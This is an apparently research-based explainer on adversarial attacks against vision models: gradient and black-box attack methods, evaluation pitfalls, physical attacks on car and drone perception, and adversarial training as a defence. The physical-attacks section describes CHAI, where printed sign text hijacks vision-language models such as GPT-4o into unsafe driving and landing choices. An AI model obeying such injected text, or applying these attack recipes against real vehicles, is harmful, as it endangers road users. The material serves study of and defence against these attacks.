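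The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method raises a pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. For a linear score, this is the worst change with an L-infinity norm of at most ε. For a deep network, it is only an estimate of the worst change, because the gradient describes the loss close to x and may point the wrong way once the image has changed by ε.

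Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Li and colleagues give the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π{xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))}.

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves the result back inside the budget. For an L-infinity budget, it limits each value to within ε of the original.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, its brightness rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image then make the gradient negative, the brightness falls to 106. The one-step method would leave it at 108, because it calculates the gradient only at the start.

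PGD stops after a fixed number of steps or as soon as the network misclassifies the image. It can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss, even though a point with higher loss exists elsewhere in the budget. Evaluators therefore usually repeat it from several random starting points and count the image as vulnerable if any run succeeds.

An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer. To make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the attacker lowers the loss for "speed limit" instead of raising the loss for "stop". This is harder because only one wrong answer counts as success, but it may be closer to what a real attacker would want.

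### The smallest change that works

PGD tests whether it can change the answer within a chosen budget. Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest budget at which any change works. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 minimises

‖x* − x‖₂² + c · g(x*),

where g is the amount by which the correct class still leads. If "stop" scores 5 and the best competitor scores 3, g is 2. Once a competitor draws level or overtakes, g is zero and only the distance matters.

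The constant c balances the two aims. Suppose that moving the image a distance d reduces the lead from 2 to 2 − 4d. The boundary is then at d = 0.5. With c = 0.1, the sum is smallest at d = 0.2, where the network still classifies the image correctly, so the attack fails. With c = 0.25 or higher, the sum is smallest at the boundary. On a real network, setting c too high may produce an unnecessarily large change, so the attacker, who doesn't know the right value in advance, tries several.

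Pixel values must also stay within their range. Carlini and Wagner computed each pixel from a new variable using the hyperbolic tangent, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. After rescaling, any value of the new variable gives a valid brightness, so the optimisation needs no further limits.

Other attacks measure the size of a perturbation by the number of input values it changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses gradients to rank pixels by their influence on the network's output, changes the most influential ones and repeats. It suits a threat model in which the attacker can change only a few pixels, but can change them drastically.

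### Search from outputs alone

All these attacks require the network's weights. Li and colleagues call this the white-box setting and distinguish two black-box settings, one where the attacker sees the score for every class and one where the attacker sees only the predicted class.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can use them to estimate the gradient. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, then lowers it, and compares the two losses to get the slope for that value. This takes two queries per value, or 5,400 for a 30-by-30-pixel colour image of a sign and about 301,000 for a 224-by-224 one. Changing many pixels at once in random directions gives a rougher estimate from fewer queries. Random search doesn't use gradients. The attacker changes part of the image, keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the others, and otherwise tries another.

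When an attacker can see only the predicted class, most small changes to the original image leave the output unchanged. The search therefore starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class, such as a photograph of a different sign, and moves it towards the original. Ten queries, each halving the interval that contains the class boundary, locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The search then takes small random steps near the boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without returning it to the original class.

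Hiding a network's weights slows an attack but does not prevent it. An attacker may also be able to avoid most queries to it by preparing the perturbation on a different network and hoping that it transfers.

### One pixel on a traffic light

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, narrowed the search by focusing on the parts of an image that people would notice. They used SIFT, an older image-processing method that involves no neural network, to find distinctive light and dark areas and give each a position, size and strength. They then turned these features into a probability map, so that the search picks pixels near strong features more often.

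They then treated the search as a two-player game. The first player chooses a feature, and the second chooses a pixel inside it and sets the pixel's values to the maximum or minimum. Play continues until the network gives a wrong answer or the image has changed too much. The reward for a successful game is 1 divided by the size of the change, so smaller changes score higher.

Monte Carlo tree search, which board-game programs also use, decides which moves to explore. It follows a path of promising moves from earlier games, adds a new move, and finishes the game with random moves. It then credits the reward to every move on the path. Over many games it spends more time on good moves but still tests some neglected ones. In the experiments the two players cooperated because the aim was to find the smallest change.

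With a limit of one minute per image, the game changed an average of 14.1 values in handwritten digits, compared with 8.5 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and at least 17 for JSMA. On CIFAR-10 it changed an average of 9 values, compared with at least 20 for JSMA. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 5.8 pixels on CIFAR-10. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attack changed between 5.8 and 17.4 values, which could be fewer or more than the game changed.

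Wicker and colleagues also tested the winner of a public competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images, a network that had scored over 90%. In three selected examples, changing one pixel made it classify two green lights as red, with 56% and 76% confidence, and a red light as green, with 90% confidence. Across 1,000 images, changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in an image was enough to change the classification, and each image took about 0.3 seconds. When the researchers tried only to make the network classify images as green, they succeeded on all 500 images that it had not already classified that way, changing an average of 3.23 values.

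Kwiatkowska, one of the three researchers, later called the traffic-light example somewhat artificial, because in practice a car's controller would rely on additional sensor input. How much that input would help depends on the sensor. A second camera would help unless the same change also caused its image to be misclassified, and a map could show that a traffic light is present. But lidar measures distance and cannot distinguish red from green.

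The attack also changed stored images, and changing one pixel of a moving car's input would require access to the car's electronics. Printed or projected attacks have to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change. The one-pixel result is better evidence about the network than about danger on the road. It shows that a network can score above 90% on a test and still give answers that depend on a single pixel.

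### A failed search proves nothing

A successful attack proves that the network has an adversarial example near one particular image, since anyone can run the network on the altered image and check the output. Kwiatkowska notes that a heuristic search that finds no adversarial examples does not guarantee that there are none.

There are too many possible perturbations to check one by one. If each value in an image can change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, it has 17 possible settings. A traffic-sign image with 2,700 values then has 17²⁷⁰⁰ versions, a number with more than 3,300 digits. The game search would eventually find the smallest change on its grid if it explored every sequence of moves, but it also faces too many possibilities. Wicker and colleagues put the number of states at roughly 50,000¹⁰⁰ for an ImageNet photograph. In practice, their program stops after a set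 time or when results stop improving.

The maximal safe radius is the largest distance from an image within which the network's answer never changes. The size of any change to the image that changes the answer is an upper limit on this radius, but a failed attack does not establish a lower limit. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) extends the game method with algorithms that compute lower limits, but these need a mathematical proof about the images the search did not visit.

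The same asymmetry affects robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose the network classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under PGD. A second attack causes errors on 100 of those 600, but fails on some images where PGD succeeded. The network's robust accuracy is then at most 50%, because an attacker can use whichever method works on each image. Adding a third attack can lower this figure but cannot raise it.

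Published robust accuracies are therefore upper limits, and some have been far too high. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They write that breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to present a new kind of failure that affects eight to thirteen defences.

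### Gradients that mislead

Many evaluations fail because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradient is zero, random or otherwise useless to the attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

Multiplying a network's final scores by 100 can make projected gradient descent (PGD) fail without making the network any less vulnerable. The highest-scoring class always stays the same, but a lead of 10 over a wrong class becomes a lead of 1,000. The calculated probability of the wrong class becomes e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so PGD cannot update the image. An evaluator who relied only on PGD would call this network robust. Carlini and Wagner's attack still works because it uses the difference between the scores directly.

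Rounding the input has a similar effect. If a defence reduces each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the network processes it, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its level the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A larger change can push the pixel to the next level and alter the answer. To find a useful direction for changing the input, the attacker applies the rounding when calculating the answer but treats it as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate, but the attacker can test each candidate perturbation on the real system.

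Several simple comparisons can expose masked gradients:

- PGD should do at least as well as the one-step method, since it can correct its direction along the way.
- An attack with access to the weights should do at least as well as one that sees only outputs. If random search succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients are misleading.
- Robust accuracy should collapse as the budget grows. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing the most common class. If an attack reports much higher accuracy at that budget, the attack has failed.

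Passing these checks does not prove that the evaluation is sound, because every attack might share the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues note that search without gradients can often break a defence. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, also advises evaluators to test random noise, consider broader threat models and tune each attack's settings for the best result.

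### Networks with built-in randomness

Some defences make random choices while computing an answer, such as how far to shift the image or which units to switch off. Because these choices change with each query, a gradient from one query may not be useful for the next, and projected gradient descent (PGD) can waste steps following random variation.

The attacker therefore tries to raise the average loss,

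Eᵣ[L(fᵣ(x + δ; θ), y)],

and estimates its gradient by averaging over many queries. Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 0.1 and randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. One query gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 queries reduces the error to 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, and 400 queries raise this to about 98%. Randomness of this kind makes the attack more expensive, which is easy to mistake for making it impossible.

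An evaluation of an attack should state how many attempts the attacker gets and how the car combines the network's answers. If the network reads an altered sign correctly with probability 0.7 on each attempt, the attack will usually fail in a single test. Over ten independent attempts, however, the probability of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A majority vote over the ten answers would still usually be right.

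### Standard suites and adaptive attacks

A researcher who chooses the attack, step size and number of steps can accidentally make a defence look strong. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks intended to prevent this. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a minimum-distance attack, and a random search that uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Li and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a way to evaluate defences automatically, without tuning.

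A fixed suite of attacks makes results from different papers easier to compare, and including a search without gradients helps detect some gradient masking. But its designers could not anticipate every later defence. If a system includes a rounding step, random choices or a separate detector, the standard attacks may fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

Adaptive evaluation means designing the attack for a specific defence, assuming the attacker knows how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues sort most defences into three groups, each needing a different attack. In one group, the network is trained on adversarial examples. It has no extra component to get around, so a carefully tuned PGD is a reasonable start. In another, the system first processes the image to remove any perturbation, so the attack's gradient calculation has to include the processing step.

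The remaining group adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. An ordinary attack may fool the classifier and still trigger the detector. The evaluator can then maximise

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · d(x + δ),

where d is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight it gets. The attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, according to Li and colleagues.

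How strong an attacker an evaluation should assume depends on its purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists protection against a real attacker as one reason to test a defence and measuring progress towards human abilities as another. The paper notes that an attacker can often reduce a system's accuracy to the level of random guessing, even when the system is more accurate than people on ordinary images. Someone attacking a car's neural network may have far less access to it than a white-box evaluation allows. White-box evaluation is still useful, because a defence that withstands it does not depend on keeping its design secret.

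### Automating the evaluation

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could write them. They searched 612,495 research papers and selected 211 that described diverse defences for images and came with code. They could run the code from only 46 of these, which gave 51 implementations because some papers had several. Most of the other code still did not run after a few hours of work, often because of outdated software or missing instructions. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong, but outsiders could not easily check more than three-quarters of the selected defences.

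For each defence, a language model agent received the paper and the code and had to produce images that fooled the system. The benchmark also included 24 defences that were rewritten to be easy to analyse for a self-study course.

| Agent | Success on 24 teaching versions | Success on 51 research versions |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the teaching versions (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 75% | 13% |
| Best on the research versions | 54% | 21% |

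Much of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of working with untidy research code, because the teaching versions were simplified implementations of published defences. An agent's success rate did not improve significantly when the researchers gave it the paper describing a successful attack on the defence.

These results date from early 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking one of the benchmark's implementations does not conclusively break the defence itself, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version. An agent's failure to break a defence would be even weaker evidence that the defence works, because a failed search does not show that no adversarial perturbation exists.

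Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026) that even the simplest version of the problem, robustness to small bounded perturbations, remains largely unsolved after a decade of research, and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They consider evaluation harder still for large language models, because researchers disagree about which outputs count as harmful, attackers can write almost anything, and text does not change in small continuous steps that a gradient could guide. People still find stronger attacks on these models than automated searches do, whereas automated attacks outperformed people on image classifiers.

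Sign classification remains in the easier category because a stop sign has one correct class, the attacker's goal can be written as a formula, and a computer can check whether an attack worked. However, Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, a sticker covers only part of a sign, but it can change the pixels there by far more than 8 brightness levels.

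## Physical attacks on driving and drone vision

Most of the attacks described so far edit a stored image. Someone at the roadside cannot do that, but can put a sticker on a sign, shine a light on it, hold up another sign or tape something over a camera. The car's own camera then turns the altered scene into pixels, so a physical attack has to work in images that the attacker never sees.

### Optimising over many views

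*CHAI* (2025), a study of attacks with printed signs, writes an image that contains the attacker's sign as

(1 − m) · x + m · a,

where the mask m is 1 for the pixels that the attacker's sign covers and 0 elsewhere, and a is the picture on that sign.

The same picture produces different pixels in every frame. Suppose a traffic sign 75 centimetres wide fills 75 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, so that each pixel covers a one-centimetre square. At 30 metres the sign is only 25 pixels wide, and each pixel averages nine of those squares. A pattern that depends on differences between neighbouring squares disappears. Motion blur, glare and sensor noise remove more of it. Random noise makes an ordinary classifier less reliable, but here it also hinders the attacker.

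Attackers respond by optimising over a whole distribution of views. They look for the picture a that maximises

Eᵥ[L(θ, v(a), y)],

where v is a randomly chosen view with its own distance, angle, lighting and noise, and v(a) is the image of the altered sign in that view. The calculation averages over simulated views, much as an attack on a randomised defence averages over queries. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe its use in ShapeShifter, an attack that led a detector to consistently identify altered stop signs as other objects under physical conditions.

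An attack that must work in many views usually works less well in any one of them. *CHAI* measured this trade-off on a model that chose a landing site for a drone. Signs designed for a single image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image but only 48.4% on new ones. Signs designed for a set of images succeeded 72.8% of the time on that set and 71.4% on new images.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which made a classifier label it as a speed-limit sign. In 2018 they extended their method, RP2 ("robust physical perturbations"), to object detectors, networks that locate objects in a scene as well as naming them. A hiding attack makes a detector miss the sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there.

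Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt RP2 and achieved a success rate of 60.5%, close to the 63.5% in the original paper by Eykholt and colleagues. The original rate fell to 18.9% on networks that the stickers were not designed for.

Later attacks often used light instead of stickers. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier classified it as 80 km/h. Another attack used flickering LEDs. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a flicker too fast for people to notice can leave stripes across the image. A third used reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and light up in headlights at night. Each of these attacks depends on a particular condition, such as sunshine or darkness.

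Researchers tested most sign attacks on networks they chose themselves, not on the software in cars on sale. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled that one system in real driving, which shows that such an attack is possible but not how many other cars it would affect.

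### Tests on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They kept the exact models secret but listed five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

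They used RP2 and two later hiding attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Because the manufacturers' networks are secret, the researchers designed each attack on two public networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the secret ones. Three attacks, two public networks and five functions gave 30 combinations. For each, they drove towards the altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons.

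Two of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.67%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the three original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which missed the sign in all three runs of each combination. The other 28 combinations failed in every run. The original rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success against a commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 had the lowest rate and succeeded in one.

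Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that sometimes works. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail all three runs about 5% of the time. The tests also took place in good light and at low speed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

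### How remembering a sign changes the outcome

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' software was storing signs in memory. To check, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory in every trial. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

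This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose that the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that the attack succeeds in each with probability p. If the periods are independent, the probabilities of success are

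hiding: pᵐ
appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

For p = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%. A conventional evaluation, which averages over frames, would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to measurements of printed stop signs from up to 30 metres away. The table shows the success rates of the hiding attacks on public networks.

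| Attack | Known network, average over frames | Known network, with memory | Other networks, average over frames | Other networks, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The appearing version of SIB shows the opposite effect. On the known network, its average over frames was about a third of the hiding version's, but with memory it reached 87.6%.

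The true rates for hiding attacks could be higher than calculated, because the periods are unlikely to be independent. Sunlight that weakens a sticker at one distance will often weaken it throughout the approach, so failures tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where the attack either succeeds in all five periods or fails in all five, hiding would succeed 50% of the time instead of 3%.

The definition of success also matters for stop signs. Wang and colleagues count a hiding attack as a failure if the car displays the sign at any moment before passing it. On the known network, RP2 hid the sign in at least 99.9% of frames between 20 and 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, even when braking hard. If it first recognises the sign at 10 metres, the attack has failed by this definition, but the car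 will still run the stop sign unless something else has already slowed it down.

### Printed commands

Some experimental vehicles decide what to do using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI) shows that such a model may treat words on a sign as an instruction. In its attack, a second language model proposes short phrases, and a search program then chooses among them and adjusts the sign's colours. The attacker sees only the target model's answers.

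The tests ran two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the freely available InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM used images from six cameras to choose an action such as braking or turning. In the tracking task, a drone had to find a police car. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images that were not used to design the sign.

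| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so in driving the attack raised the rate of that answer by only about 18 percentage points. The attack worked better on GPT-4o, which the paper attributes to that model's better text recognition.

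The Decoder's article *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports success rates of 81.8% for driving, 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking. The paper's tables for GPT-4o, on the images used to design the signs, show the same figure for driving but 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking.

The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in driving examples. Words have an advantage over abstract patterns because a sign conveys the same message from every angle at which it is legible. Simulated rain barely changed the success rate for landing with GPT-4o but lowered the rate for tracking from 91% to 80%.

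Most of these tests did not involve a vehicle. For the driving task, the researchers digitally added signs to recorded street photographs, and the drone images came from simulators. There were just over a hundred images in total. In one test, a simulated drone flew towards two roofs and followed the model's choice between them. It always chose the safer roof without the attack, but a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the other in 92% of runs.

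The only physical test used a small robot car in a hallway, with another robot blocking its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the other robot, and 92.5% with the sign beside the path. For InternVL, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because of the sign.

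Two industry sources in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) say the attack does not threaten current cars. A representative of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, says it would matter only if a car relied solely on such a model for sensing and control. An unnamed source at a self-driving company says no production car does so yet. Both have an interest in reassuring the public, but the experiments don't contradict them, because in every test the model's output determined the final decision.

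### False distances

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the closer it is, the larger the shift. Suppose an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 8 or 16 pixels. Since distance is inversely proportional to the shift, the object seems to be 15 or 7.5 metres away.

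*DoubleStar* (2021) explains that matching algorithms pair features that look alike and are in plausible positions, without identifying the objects they belong to. Its attack shone two bright lights at a stereo camera, and the software matched one light with the other and reported an obstacle that did not exist. According to *DepthVanish* (2025), however, most research on attacking stereo vision had altered digital images and relied on full access to the network.

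Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the apparent distance of real obstacles. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. They also tested a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

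In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The researchers ran their vehicle experiments at a controlled test site and showed in simulation that the attack could work at up to 40 km/h. Unexpected braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a car may brake too late if an obstacle seems farther away than it is.

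This attack does not require searching for an adversarial pattern. The same error can also occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects contain repeating patterns too. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, therefore describes the weakness as a safety problem as well as a security one.

### Tape on the sensor

An attacker can also alter the sensor itself. In August 2026, researchers from Munich, including Calipari, presented a "perspective-shift attack" on cameras and lidar at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker has to place a specific tape over the sensor. This requires physical contact, but both kinds of sensor are accessible from outside the car. Laskov's summary gives no success rates, so it does not show how often the attack would cause a dangerous error.

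Like a dirty lens, the tape would affect only one car but could distort every frame that the sensor records.

### Component failure and system failure

When a network misses a sign or gives a wrong distance, a component has failed, but the system fails only if the vehicle does something dangerous as a result. The error may have no effect if the car has already stored the sign in memory, data from another sensor contradict the error, or a driver notices it. For example, Ismail argues that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign would still detect cross traffic and brake, though this would help only if the other sensors detected the traffic in time.

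The studies differ in how far along this chain they went. In the production cars, Wang and colleagues measured whether the car displayed the sign. An error there is a failure of one function in a car that still has a human driver. Most of the *CHAI* results concern a model's answer, although the simulated drone also acted on it. The stereo attack went furthest with real equipment, since it triggered a braking decision in the driving software. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), researchers need end-to-end tests to learn how attacks on components affect a vehicle's control, but they mostly run such tests in simulation because of cost and safety.

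A successful attack on one component is therefore weak evidence that a complete vehicle is vulnerable, and it is becoming weaker as vehicles combine more kinds of sensor. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe a growing reliance on systems that merge data from cameras, lidar and radar. Combining sensors does not remove the risk, however. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that feeds the lidar false data consistent with the camera's, so that the two sensors appear to agree.

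The attacks also differ in how much effort they take. Holding up a printed sign is easy, but finding words and colours that work takes repeated access to the same model or a similar one. For the stereo attack, the attacker must put a pattern on the obstacle, and for the tape, they must have access to the car. Without a car of the same model to practise on, an attacker targeting production sign recognition would have had little idea which of the 30 combinations to choose.

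Someone who just wants to cause an accident at a junction could remove or cover the stop sign, which would endanger human drivers too. An adversarial sticker is harder to notice because people can still read the sign, so they may not report it. That makes it more useful to someone who wants to harm only automated cars or avoid discovery.

None of these studies documents such an attack on a vehicle in public traffic. This is some evidence that these attacks are rare, but a successful one could be hard to recognise. A car that ran a stop sign because of a sticker would look much like a car that had missed an ordinary sign, unless investigators examined the sign or the car had stored its camera images.

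## Defences by training and by added noise

A manufacturer can make a sign classifier harder to attack by changing how it trains the network or how the network computes an answer. Adding random noise to the training images is not enough. In experiments by Sutton and colleagues, even the strongest noise left the average share of vulnerable images unchanged. Adversarial training instead adds images altered by an attack. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, which makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Other defences add randomness to try to confuse the attacker, and the evidence for them is mainly that attacks have failed.

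### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the engineer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep even this loss low. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each training step has four parts:

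1. Draw a random batch of labelled images.
2. Start each image at a random point within the budget and run PGD for several steps, with the weights fixed.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

The program attacks each image again in every later epoch, because the weights have changed and a different perturbation may now be the worst.

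Part 4 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a typical network, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

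Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on images from the one-step gradient attack. Mądry and colleagues showed that this fails for larger budgets, because the attack produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them. The resulting networks had no resistance to PGD. Training with seven steps of PGD worked better. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, a network trained this way correctly classified 50.0% of images under a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

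An attacker who could not see the weights did worse. The robust network's accuracy was 64.2% when Mądry and colleagues prepared the perturbations on a separately trained network of the same robust design, and 86.0%, almost the same as with no attack, when they used a copy trained only on ordinary images.

The method depends on how close PGD comes to the worst case. To test this, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Later evidence is mixed. According to Li and colleagues, a 2018 study found that adversarial training survived strong attacks that defeated many other defences. However, *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) cites later work that found some gradient masking in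 adversarially trained networks too. A low training loss under PGD therefore does not prove robustness.

### The cost of a training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure compute in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. The backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the step counts as three.

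Their adversarial training step takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes. Each of the ten attack steps takes the equivalent of two, because it needs a forward pass and a gradient for the pixels alone. The attack also needs one forward pass on the clean image, for a total of 21. The weight update takes the equivalent of another six because it processes both the clean and the attacked version of each image. Each step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, so the car needs no extra computing power.

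Robust networks also tend to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks could learn to classify ordinary images accurately. A boundary that keeps every allowed version of an image on the correct side has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the original images.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

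Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two signs differ slightly in 10,000 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value averages 0.005 above mid-grey for one sign and 0.005 below for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.25. A single value is nearly useless for telling the signs apart, but the sum of all 10,000 differs from the midpoint by 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 25, so a classifier that uses the sum is right about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.03 can shift the sum by 300 and make the classifier wrong practically every time. A robust classifier has to ignore these pixels and give up the accuracy they provide.

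Engineers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to trade for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, a training loss that combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of each image. A higher weight on the penalty favours robustness.

Their best network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary networks exceed 99%. It therefore makes at least six times as many errors on clean images, although the networks also differ in design. A car meets far more ordinary signs than attacked ones, so a manufacturer that used such a defence could cause more misread signs than it prevents.

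### Progress since 2017

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences using the AutoAttack suite. On CIFAR-10, with the same budget of 8 levels, a 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues has 59.53% robust accuracy. The best result rose to 71.07% by 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024. The 45.8% from 2017 was measured with PGD alone, so AutoAttack would probably give a lower figure for that network.

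Much of the recent progress comes from more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers train image generators on them and use the output as additional examples. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million synthetic images mixed with real ones. They also found that earlier networks were too large for the amount of computation used to train them. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, did about one percentage point better.

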